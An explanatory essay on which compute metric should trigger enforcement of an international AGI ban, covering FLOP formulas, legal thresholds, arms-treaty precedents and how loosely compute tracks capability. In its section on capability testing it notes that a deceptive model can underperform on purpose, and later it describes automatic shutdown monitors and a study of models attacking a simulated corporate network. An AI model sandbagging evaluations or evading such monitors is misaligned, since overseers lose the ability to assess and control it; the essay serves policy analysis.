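# Which compute metric should trigger enforcement of a ban on AGI development?

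## What would a compute trigger measure, and why measure compute at all?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and campaign groups want governments to ban its development, or at least halt it until developers can show they know how to build it safely. A ban needs a way to tell forbidden projects from ordinary computer use. Existing drafts rely heavily on compute, meaning both the arithmetic that chips perform when a developer trains an AI model and the hardware that performs it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and describes a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible.

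A compute trigger has two parts, a measured quantity and a fixed value, and crossing that value sets off enforcement without further judgement by anybody. The monitor, which may be an agency or an AI system, watches for the crossing and acts on it. There are at least five quantities to choose from, and they differ because of how developers make a large model.

### From chips to a model

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters. The parameters and their fixed arrangement, the architecture, determine the model's output for any given input. Training sets the parameters. The developer's software feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large training run does this over trillions of tokens.

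The first and usually largest training run is called pre-training. Post-training follows, and can include fine-tuning on narrower examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Using the finished model is called inference, and the parameters no longer change at that stage. The stages overlap in practice. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that developers now train models on text that other models generated, and that some newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation.

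Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and an AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of them in parallel. NVIDIA's H100 can do 989 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses that speed as its unit of computing capacity, the H100-equivalent. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants a worldwide halt. The treaty would stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research and so open the way to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

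A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 8,000 years to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP, a total that regulations repeatedly use as a marker for the largest models. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips into a cluster, so that the chips can work on one job together.

FLOP counts the arithmetic done, while FLOP/s is the speed at which a chip or cluster does it. The two are easy to confuse, especially because some authors write FLOPs for the total and FLOPS for the speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week. The difference matters a great deal in law, because a limit on FLOP restricts what a developer does over weeks or months, whereas a limit on FLOP/s restricts the machine and applies even if nobody is training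 anything on it.

### Two ways to the same total

Anyone who wants a run's total can work it out from the model or from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its guidance for companies under the EU's AI Act. From the model side the formula is

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. Working backwards, to find how each parameter contributed to the error, costs about twice as much again, which adds 4. By this formula a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP,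 to use one of the Commission's examples. Repeats count: another model in the same guidance went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, and that makes $D$ about 10 trillion. The formula holds for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. For models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, Epoch AI counts the active ones.

From the hardware side,

$$C = N \cdot H \cdot U \cdot L$$

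where $N$ is the number of chips, $H$ the peak speed of each, $L$ the length of the run in seconds and $U$ the utilization, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips really achieve. They never achieve all of it, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large distributed runs at 30–50%.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and keeps them at 40%. Their combined working speed is

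$$100{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \approx 3.96 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

and $10^{26}$ FLOP at that speed takes about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The model formula gives an idea of what comes out at the end: $10^{26}$ FLOP is enough to train a dense model of one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. A monitor with access to both sets of figures can check one against the other.

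With a tenth of the chips, the same run takes about 290 days. A limit on cluster size therefore limits total compute only to the extent that developers are unwilling to wait. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they propose leaving clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. They calculate that, on optimistic settings, such a cluster would have to run for two years to reach the total at which their draft forbids training.

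### Five places to put the line

The candidate metrics sit at different points along the way from chip to cluster to training run to model.

- A chip count is the number of AI chips somebody holds, sometimes weighted by total processing performance (TPP), an export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations.
- Cluster size is the combined peak speed of a connected set of chips, in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents.
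- Interconnect bandwidth and accelerator memory describe how the cluster hangs together: how much data per second can pass between chips, and how large a model their fast memory can hold.
- Training compute is the total FLOP of the run.
- Effective compute is that total multiplied by the efficiency that better algorithms have added since some reference date, which brings it closest to what the finished model can do.

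Most of these are parts of the hardware formula. A chip count is $N$, cluster size is $N \cdot H$, and training compute is the product of all the terms. Bandwidth and memory aren't separate terms, but they strongly affect $U$, since slow connections leave chips idle. Effective compute needs another multiplier, which inspectors can't determine from the hardware.

### Why limit an input

Limits on compute are a substitute for limits on what AI systems can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer a rule about the trained system's capabilities, but that no one can confidently predict these before training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that by the time the developer knows, it may be too late, because a dangerous system that already exists may be impossible to contain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions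 for governing AI, observes that people often learn of a capability only once a system is in use.

Intervening before training is also more practical, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, while running it takes far fewer and can be done by anyone who obtains a copy of the parameters. Scher and colleagues note that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training, using much more invasive measures.

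Companies predict the results of big training runs from small ones using scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error. The institute has two objections to basing a ban on capability forecasts made this way. Prediction error means little until someone relates it to real abilities, which is notoriously hard. Scaling laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving fast.

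A better alternative is to test the model partway through the run and stop if something alarming turns up. Scher and colleagues provide for this in the medium-sized runs that their draft allows under supervision. Such testing is harder to rely on as the main safeguard. Heim and Koessler point out that testers struggle to prove the absence of a capability, that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change the result, and that a company, or a deceptive model, can underperform on purpose. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that a test for known dangers misses the unknown ones. They would still use broad capability tests to decide where the compute threshold should move over time, which seems sensible.

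All of this supports limiting some input, but choosing compute takes a further argument. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to count. The number of parameters is easy to count, but Heim and Koessler note that developers can reduce it by pruning a trained model without necessarily making the model less capable. Training compute reflects both parameters and data, as the first formula shows. It also depends on physical goods from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten list one dominant chip manufacturer, three makers of the fast memory and a single producer of the most advanced lithography machines. Developers also know in advance how much compute they will use, because a run of this size costs too much to start without a plan.

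A compute limit stops some harmless projects and may miss dangerous ones that need little compute. Scher and colleagues accept the first problem and propose exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. To address the second, they want restrictions on AI research itself. This is a lot to ask for, and it suggests they don't think compute limits are enough on their own.

### Three tests for a metric

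Heim and Koessler credit training compute with six useful features. For comparing triggers under a ban, three tests cover most of the ground.

The first is whether a monitor can observe the quantity, preferably in advance and without relying on the developer's word. Even with a formula, someone has to supply honest values for the variables. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the AI Act and the former US executive order on AI both set numerical compute thresholds, but neither provided an independent technical way to check the figures companies report. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues, however, that cloud companies can easily identify a customer's total because they bill for chips by the hour. This is a little too optimistic, because chip-hours give $N$ and $L$, but the cloud company must still measure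 or assume $U$. Cloud billing records also don't cover developers who own their chips.

Second, the metric should be hard to game, meaning that a developer can't easily lower the measured number and keep the capability. A benchmark score is easy to game because the developer can train the model to do badly on the test. Training compute is harder to game because, as Heim and Koessler argue, a developer who uses less of it with the same algorithms gets a weaker model. A developer might still exploit the definition of training compute by splitting a run across several sites or building on a model that somebody else has already trained.

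The third test is how closely the metric tracks dangerous capability. Training compute is a rough proxy for it, though how rough is disputed. Improving a metric on one test can also make it worse on another. Effective compute should track capability more closely than raw training compute does, but to calculate it a monitor has to measure the model's performance, which brings back most of the problems with capability tests.

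### When nobody weighs the case

A mediocre metric is good enough for present-day rules because officials can correct its mistakes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a company whose model crosses the EU's compute line may argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that stayed below the line. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and less definitive its consequences should be. They think compute should be used to select models for closer examination, but generally not to decide what happens to them.

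A trigger in the strict sense leads to enforcement without further investigation. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, suggest hardware that could automatically shut down a large cluster when it exceeds a threshold. Any weakness in the metric then causes wrong or missed shutdowns. Suppose a monitor of the 100,000 H100s discussed earlier can count chips and days but has to guess at utilization. Epoch AI's typical range for utilization puts the crossing of $10^{26}$ FLOP anywhere between day 23 and day 39. A regulator would ask the company for its logs, but an automatic system has to act on a particular day. If its designers assume full utilization so that it never misses a crossing, it shuts the cluster down on day 12, when a run at 40% utilization has used only 40% of its allowance.

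Definitions cause the same trouble. The Commission considers it infeasible to list exactly which computation counts towards a training total, so it gives companies a general rule and some examples. Officials can apply a general rule to cases nobody foresaw, but an automatic enforcer needs the exact list, which developers could read to find computation that doesn't count.

There is still a real case for the fixed number. Scher and colleagues point out that treaties often use quantitative caps because they prevent disputes over what vaguer language means. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Governments that do not trust each other may see an official's discretion as a loophole. Discretion is also slow, and a month is not long to review a run, hear the developer's objections and reach a decision.

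If Heim and Koessler's principle carries over to a ban, an automatic trigger should start with something reversible, such as pausing the chips, and people should decide on anything permanent. A false alarm would then do less harm. But a dangerous run that stays below the threshold would still not set off the trigger, and that is the error supporters of a ban fear most.

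## Where have such lines been drawn so far?

Governments have been setting compute thresholds in law since 2023, and campaigners for a ban have proposed several more. Nearly all of these thresholds are based on total training compute, and some add a limit on cluster speed. The consequences for a developer who crosses a threshold vary much more than the metric does.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, identifies President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the European Union had included a threshold in its AI Act, and California and New York passed laws with thresholds in 2025. Three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring a bill in Congress also containing a threshold, which the House sent to committee in July 2026, according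 to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The proposed bans come from a small circle of researchers and campaigners. Scher and colleagues wrote one, and Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote another. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and co-authors wrote *A Narrow Path* (2025), and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Miotti also helped write a draft treaty for a global compute cap in 2023. The remaining proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The figures below for Miotti and Aguirre come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

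| Law or proposal | Line | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | $10^{26}$ FLOP; $10^{23}$ FLOP if the training data are mainly biological sequences | Developer reports training plans, test results and security measures to the government |
| The same order | Cluster of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s in one data center, networked at over 100 gigabits per second | Owner reports the cluster's location and size |
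| EU AI Act (2024) | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Law presumes "systemic risk"; developer must test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Developer publishes safety information and reports serious incidents; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025, since amended) | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Much as in California, for large developers |
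| FRONTIER Act (US bill, 2026) | $10^{26}$ FLOP, plus tests of revenue and spending | Developer publishes a safety framework and undergoes audits |
| Compute-cap treaty draft (2023) | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Forbidden |
| | $10^{21}$ FLOP | Regulated |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | $10^{24}$ FLOP; $10^{23}$ FLOP for post-training | Forbidden |
| | $10^{22}$ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
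| If Anyone Builds It | Same values as Scher and colleagues | Forbidden, reported or monitored in the same way |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Forbidden, on one reading |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | $10^{27}$ FLOP; cluster of $10^{19}$ FLOP/s | Forbidden |
| | $10^{25}$ FLOP; cluster of $10^{17}$ FLOP/s | Needs a license |
| Aguirre (2025) | $10^{27}$ FLOP; cluster of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | Forbidden |
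| | $10^{25}$ FLOP; cluster of $10^{18}$ FLOP/s | Needs a license |

### Laws use the line to pick out models

No law in the table bans a training run simply because it is large. A developer that crosses the line takes on extra duties, and people then examine the model itself. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends this approach, as do Heim and Koessler.

This purpose explains why the legal lines are fairly high. Legislators wanted to reach a few large companies and leave universities and small firms alone. The article counts only two models above $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2017 but more than 200 by the time of writing, so a line there would have given regulators a lot of paperwork about models that had not yet posed extreme risks. The exception was biology, where the executive order set the line a thousand times lower because specialized models can be dangerous with far less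 compute than a large language model uses.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) narrows the group further by counting a developer above $10^{26}$ FLOP as "large" only if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organization also assesses whether their safeguards are adequate.

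This seems reasonable for a disclosure law, but it would be a bad way to enforce a ban, since military laboratories and secret projects have no revenue.

The bill also has a procedure for changing the line that a ban could not copy. It lets a Commerce Department official raise the $10^{26}$ figure by regulation, after considering factors that include advances in algorithmic efficiency. But better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the line, and only Congress could do that, by passing another law. The European Commission can move the EU's line in either direction.

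The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It* lets the head of the new agency change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the agency's executive council approves it. A monitor that acts automatically would need a secure way to receive such changes, and whoever controlled that channel would in effect control the ban.

### The strict lines differ by a factor of 1,000

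Some of the bans forbid training at $10^{24}$ FLOP and others only at $10^{27}$, while Al Ramiah and colleagues set the line in between. The cluster of 100,000 H100s discussed earlier, running at 40% of its top speed, would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about seven hours, $10^{25}$ in nearly three days, and $10^{27}$ in about 290 days.

A line at $10^{24}$ FLOP is lower than the training compute of models that many people already use. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Their draft would let people keep using existing models but forbid anyone to train a new one on that scale. They set the line this low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and a line that is too high does far more damage than one that is too low. They also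 expect algorithms and data to improve before any treaty comes into force, so a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP then will be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same amount today.

By contrast, a line at $10^{27}$ FLOP was far above existing practice when its supporters proposed it. According to *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) short guide to the draft by Scher and colleagues, about 30 models had exceeded even $10^{25}$ FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. The higher line would therefore have limited further growth in training runs, while the lower one would have reversed growth that had already happened. Which line someone prefers depends mostly on how close they think existing models are to danger and how much they expect algorithms to improve under a ban.

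The numbers are also less settled than a table suggests. Miotti worked on both the 2023 draft, which set its line at $10^{24}$ FLOP, and *A Narrow Path*, which set its line a thousand times higher. *If Anyone Builds It* calls its values best guesses that need further study. It is also unclear whether the figure listed for Al Ramiah and colleagues is a strict limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list $10^{25}$ FLOP as one, but the Al Ramiah paper mentions the figure as an example from regulatory proposals, where crossing it leads to "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the stricter reading deserves some weight.

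The gap narrows once the cluster limits come in. Dividing a proposal's limit on total compute by its limit on speed gives the time that the largest legal cluster would need to reach the total:

$$\text{Miotti: } \frac{10^{27}}{10^{19}} = 10^{8}\ \text{s} \approx 3.2\ \text{years} \qquad \text{Aguirre: } \frac{10^{27}}{10^{20}} = 10^{7}\ \text{s} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

Those times assume full speed. At 40% utilization, they rise to about eight years under Miotti's proposal and 290 days under Aguirre's. Few developers would wait eight years for a model, so Miotti's cluster limit would usually restrict training more than his limit on total compute. A one-year run on the largest cluster he would allow would reach only about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. For a run of that length, Aguirre's two limits allow roughly the same amount of compute. Miotti's strict cluster limit is equivalent to about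 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's is equivalent to about 101,000, the size at which the executive order required only a report.

Most of the bans also have a lower line, usually a hundredth of the strict one, which gives the monitor some warning. Under the treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It*, a government must report any run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP before it starts, and hand over the training code and an estimate of the total compute. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. Above the strict line, the draft presumes that unauthorized development aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. Of all these texts, this one comes closest to a trigger that needs no further judgement. The 2023 draft would have made governments rehearse stopping a run before it crossed the line, or immediately afterwards.

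### Recent American proposals that look at harm or capability

Not every current proposal for stopping AI development relies on compute. Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill in Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk. Applying these thresholds requires someone to predict what a model will do, because the risk can't be measured at a data center.

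Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a wider set of rules in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles, including a "speed limit" meant to prevent AI systems from taking over all the work of improving AI. For the speed limit, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait depends on how much stronger the model is, so a monitor would need a measure of capability, such as the text-prediction score that OpenAI's leaders have since suggested for their own proposed limits.

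These proposals would track danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but they can be applied only once a model exists, which is too late for a ban.

### What arms treaties counted

Arms negotiators also had to choose what to measure. They cared about military power, which can't be counted, so they had to settle on something the other side could check. MIRI lists several of their treaties as precedents for a limit on AI training, and some of those treaties went wrong in instructive ways.

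The 150-kiloton cap of 1974, in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, was hard to check. Neither superpower could measure the other's explosions directly, so each recorded the seismic waves and worked back to the yield. The relationship is roughly

$$m = a + 0.75 \log_{10} Y$$

where $m$ is the seismic magnitude, $Y$ the yield in kilotons and $a$ a constant that depends on the local geology. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried the waves better than the rock under Nevada, where the Americans had calibrated their formula. A difference of 0.3 to 0.4 in $a$ was enough to make a Soviet test look about two and a half to three and a half times as large as it was. American officials corrected for this, but they and outside seismologists disagreed for years about the size of the correction. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists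 thought the same records were consistent with compliance.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over test yields by measuring explosions at each other's test sites, starting with a joint experiment in 1988, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in 1990. They had agreed early on that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI monitor that has to guess at utilization from outside faces similar uncertainty, but the allowance for small breaches would be harder to copy. A test slightly over the 150-kiloton limit did little harm by itself, while supporters of an AGI ban fear that a single successful run could cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

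The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by weight. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large ships, and Japan 315,000, with no single ship above 35,000 tons. The negotiators had to agree on how to measure a ship's weight, and they chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel, so that navies with long distances to cover would not have to give up armor or guns for range.

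The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many cruisers a navy could build. The major navies soon built cruisers up to the size limit, including some that would probably have been smaller without it. Several Japanese and Italian ships were well over 10,000 tons, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect them. A limit on the compute of each training run would likewise allow any number of runs just below it. This gap matters more if developers can combine the results of many runs than if the danger comes from one very capable model.

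SALT I, the first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic missiles, is the most worrying precedent for a compute trigger. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. Launchers did well on the first two tests for a metric, because satellites could see them and they were hard to hide or build quickly. But engineers had already learned to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. An American Minuteman III carried three, and a Poseidon submarine missile about ten. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s while the number of launchers hardly changed, and the Soviet total grew even faster. Better algorithms weaken a limit on chips or FLOP in a similar way, because developers can get more from each unit while staying within the limit.

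Later negotiators tried to count the warheads. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors could not open every missile, so the treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type and let inspectors check a sample. It deliberately undercounted the weapons on some bombers by counting a plane without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The closest equivalent for AI would be to assign each FLOP an agreed capability value, which negotiators would have to revise whenever training methods improved.

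## How closely does training compute track dangerous capability?

To agree on a capability value for each FLOP, negotiators would have to start from scaling laws, the best-established link between compute and what a model learns. Scaling laws relate compute to prediction error very reliably. But prediction error is a much less reliable guide to particular abilities, and a ban is meant to prevent only the dangerous ones.

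### What scaling laws predict

Developers measure prediction error as "loss". They run the model on text it hasn't seen and average the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each actual next token. A perfect predictor would score zero, but no real model can, because text is partly unpredictable.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist who went on to co-found Anthropic, and colleagues showed that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. Two years later researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

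$$\text{loss} \approx 1.69 + \frac{406}{P^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

$P$ is again the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the unpredictability that would remain no matter how large the model was. Other researchers later used the same data and got somewhat different constants but the same general shape.

A developer who follows the DeepMind team's rule of thumb uses about 20 tokens per parameter. With $10^{24}$ FLOP, that means 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of about 1.92. With $10^{26}$ FLOP, the parameter and token counts are each ten times larger, and the loss is about 1.80. This hundredfold increase in compute, which separates Scher and colleagues' strict threshold from the one in California's law, reduces the loss by about 6%. Perplexity, which restates the loss as the number of equally likely options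 for the next token that would leave the model equally uncertain, falls from 6.8 to 6.1.

Nobody can tell from those numbers whether the larger model could break into a company's network.

### From prediction error to ability

Small improvements in accuracy can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 5% of its attempts. At 99% per step it will finish about 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. This example is simplified, since real AI agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but it shows how steady progress in prediction can look like a sudden new ability. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many such jumps are real and how many come from all-or-nothing scoring. The distinction matters less to a monitor than to a scientist, because a cyberattack also mostly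 either succeeds or fails.

Ability also has no natural unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models tested on different ones can be compared. Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions and a high score shows mainly that a model tends to do well on benchmarks. The essay compares loss to reaction time, which has some relation to intelligence but not a linear one.

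Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show how loosely training compute can track capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released its record of pre-training loss and suggested that AI companies use loss to set common limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's record and several objections. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. The scores below use Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI and come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on Kaplan's post.

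| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared, but within each company, models with nearly the same loss differ by 10 to 22 points in score. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 but predicted text better, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

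A limit on training compute would probably have led to the same mistake, since OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model at release. According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to capability than pre-training loss.

The relationship also changes over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. 机器之心 reports that they found no comparable acceleration in the ECI.

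### How well compute predicts benchmark scores

Researchers can compare training compute with benchmark results directly, without using loss. The comparison makes most sense between models of about the same age, because better algorithms let newer models do more with the same compute.

In early 2026 Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson compared training compute with performance for 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, allowing for release date and developer. Among the best models, training compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. It mattered much less among weaker models, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. So compute is a good guide to which company is ahead at a given moment, but a much worse guide to how capable a mid-sized model will be. A ban set at $10^{24}$ or $10^{25}$ FLOP would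 apply to mid-sized models.

A single ability is also harder to predict than an average of many. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this in 2024 by extrapolating results to models with ten times the compute. Forecasts of the combined score on a set of difficult language tasks were off by about 6 percentage points on average, and forecasts for individual tasks by about 18. The error for individual tasks matters more for a ban, because a single ability, such as designing a virus, might make a model dangerous.

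Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so all such studies have to rely on estimates based on hardware, prices and speed. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If estimators assume that an impressive model must have been a large one, that assumption produces part of the correlation between compute and performance. It is unclear how much of the correlation this explains, and the estimates are least reliable for the frontier models, where the correlation looks strongest.

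### Frontier models below $10^{26}$ FLOP

Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work*. LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Kaplan's post as adding that "[i]n many cases they used considerably less", and notes a later clarification that the totals include post-training.

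In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who has published estimates of training compute, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more. He considers a case in which the original Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and methods discovered since have made training about three times as efficient. A developer would then still need about $10^{26}$ FLOP to train an equally capable model today. On those guesses, a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would be right at the frontier, with no safety margin.

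David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the frontier higher. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he associated leading models with roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP days before Kaplan's post. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kaplan, who was describing most Claude models, not the largest model at every company. But if training compute differs by a factor of ten or more among frontier companies, no single number marks the frontier.

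In California, a company with one model above the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold counts as a frontier developer, but its other models may fall below the threshold, however capable they are. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised this possibility soon after California passed its law, and noted that the state must report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP since June 2026. Sacks objects that a lower threshold would burden smaller developers and so help the richest ones. That's a fair concern about a disclosure law, but it matters little for a ban, which is meant to stop developers of any size.

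The figure is a bigger problem for bans with high thresholds. At 40% utilization, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow reaches $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 290 days, so a developer could train one of these frontier-pushing Claude models within a year without crossing either strict limit. The developer would still need a license because the project would exceed the proposal's lower thresholds. Safety would then depend on licensing officials rather than on the automatic part of the ban.

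Scher and colleagues' threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP does far better. A model would fall below it only if it used less than a hundredth of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and "considerably less" probably doesn't mean that little. Al Ramiah and colleagues' threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP is harder to judge without the compute totals for individual models.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP, even with no limit on how fast it does research internally. Anthropic has an interest here, since Kaplan was arguing for limits based on other measures. But there is little reason to doubt the basic fact it disclosed, because the company knows its own training totals and the disclosure weakens the case for a threshold that many of its models would escape.

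backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier training takes less hardware than its designers assumed, a hidden cluster becomes dangerous sooner. Another commenter draws the same conclusion: covert projects would be easier, so a pause couldn't last as long.

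### Capability added after training

A training total also leaves out inference compute, the compute used when people run the model. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and an agent can spend hours trying different approaches to a problem. More inference compute often gives better results from the same parameters.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured the effect in early 2026. Its researchers built a simulated corporate network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. They let models attack it with different token budgets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the budget, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. The person running the attack needed no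 special skill to get this improvement, only money for more tokens.

The extra compute is tiny compared with training. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 100 million tokens take about

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{8} = 2 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or one five-millionth of a $10^{26}$ training run. A single H100 at 40% utilization could do that much arithmetic in about 14 hours.

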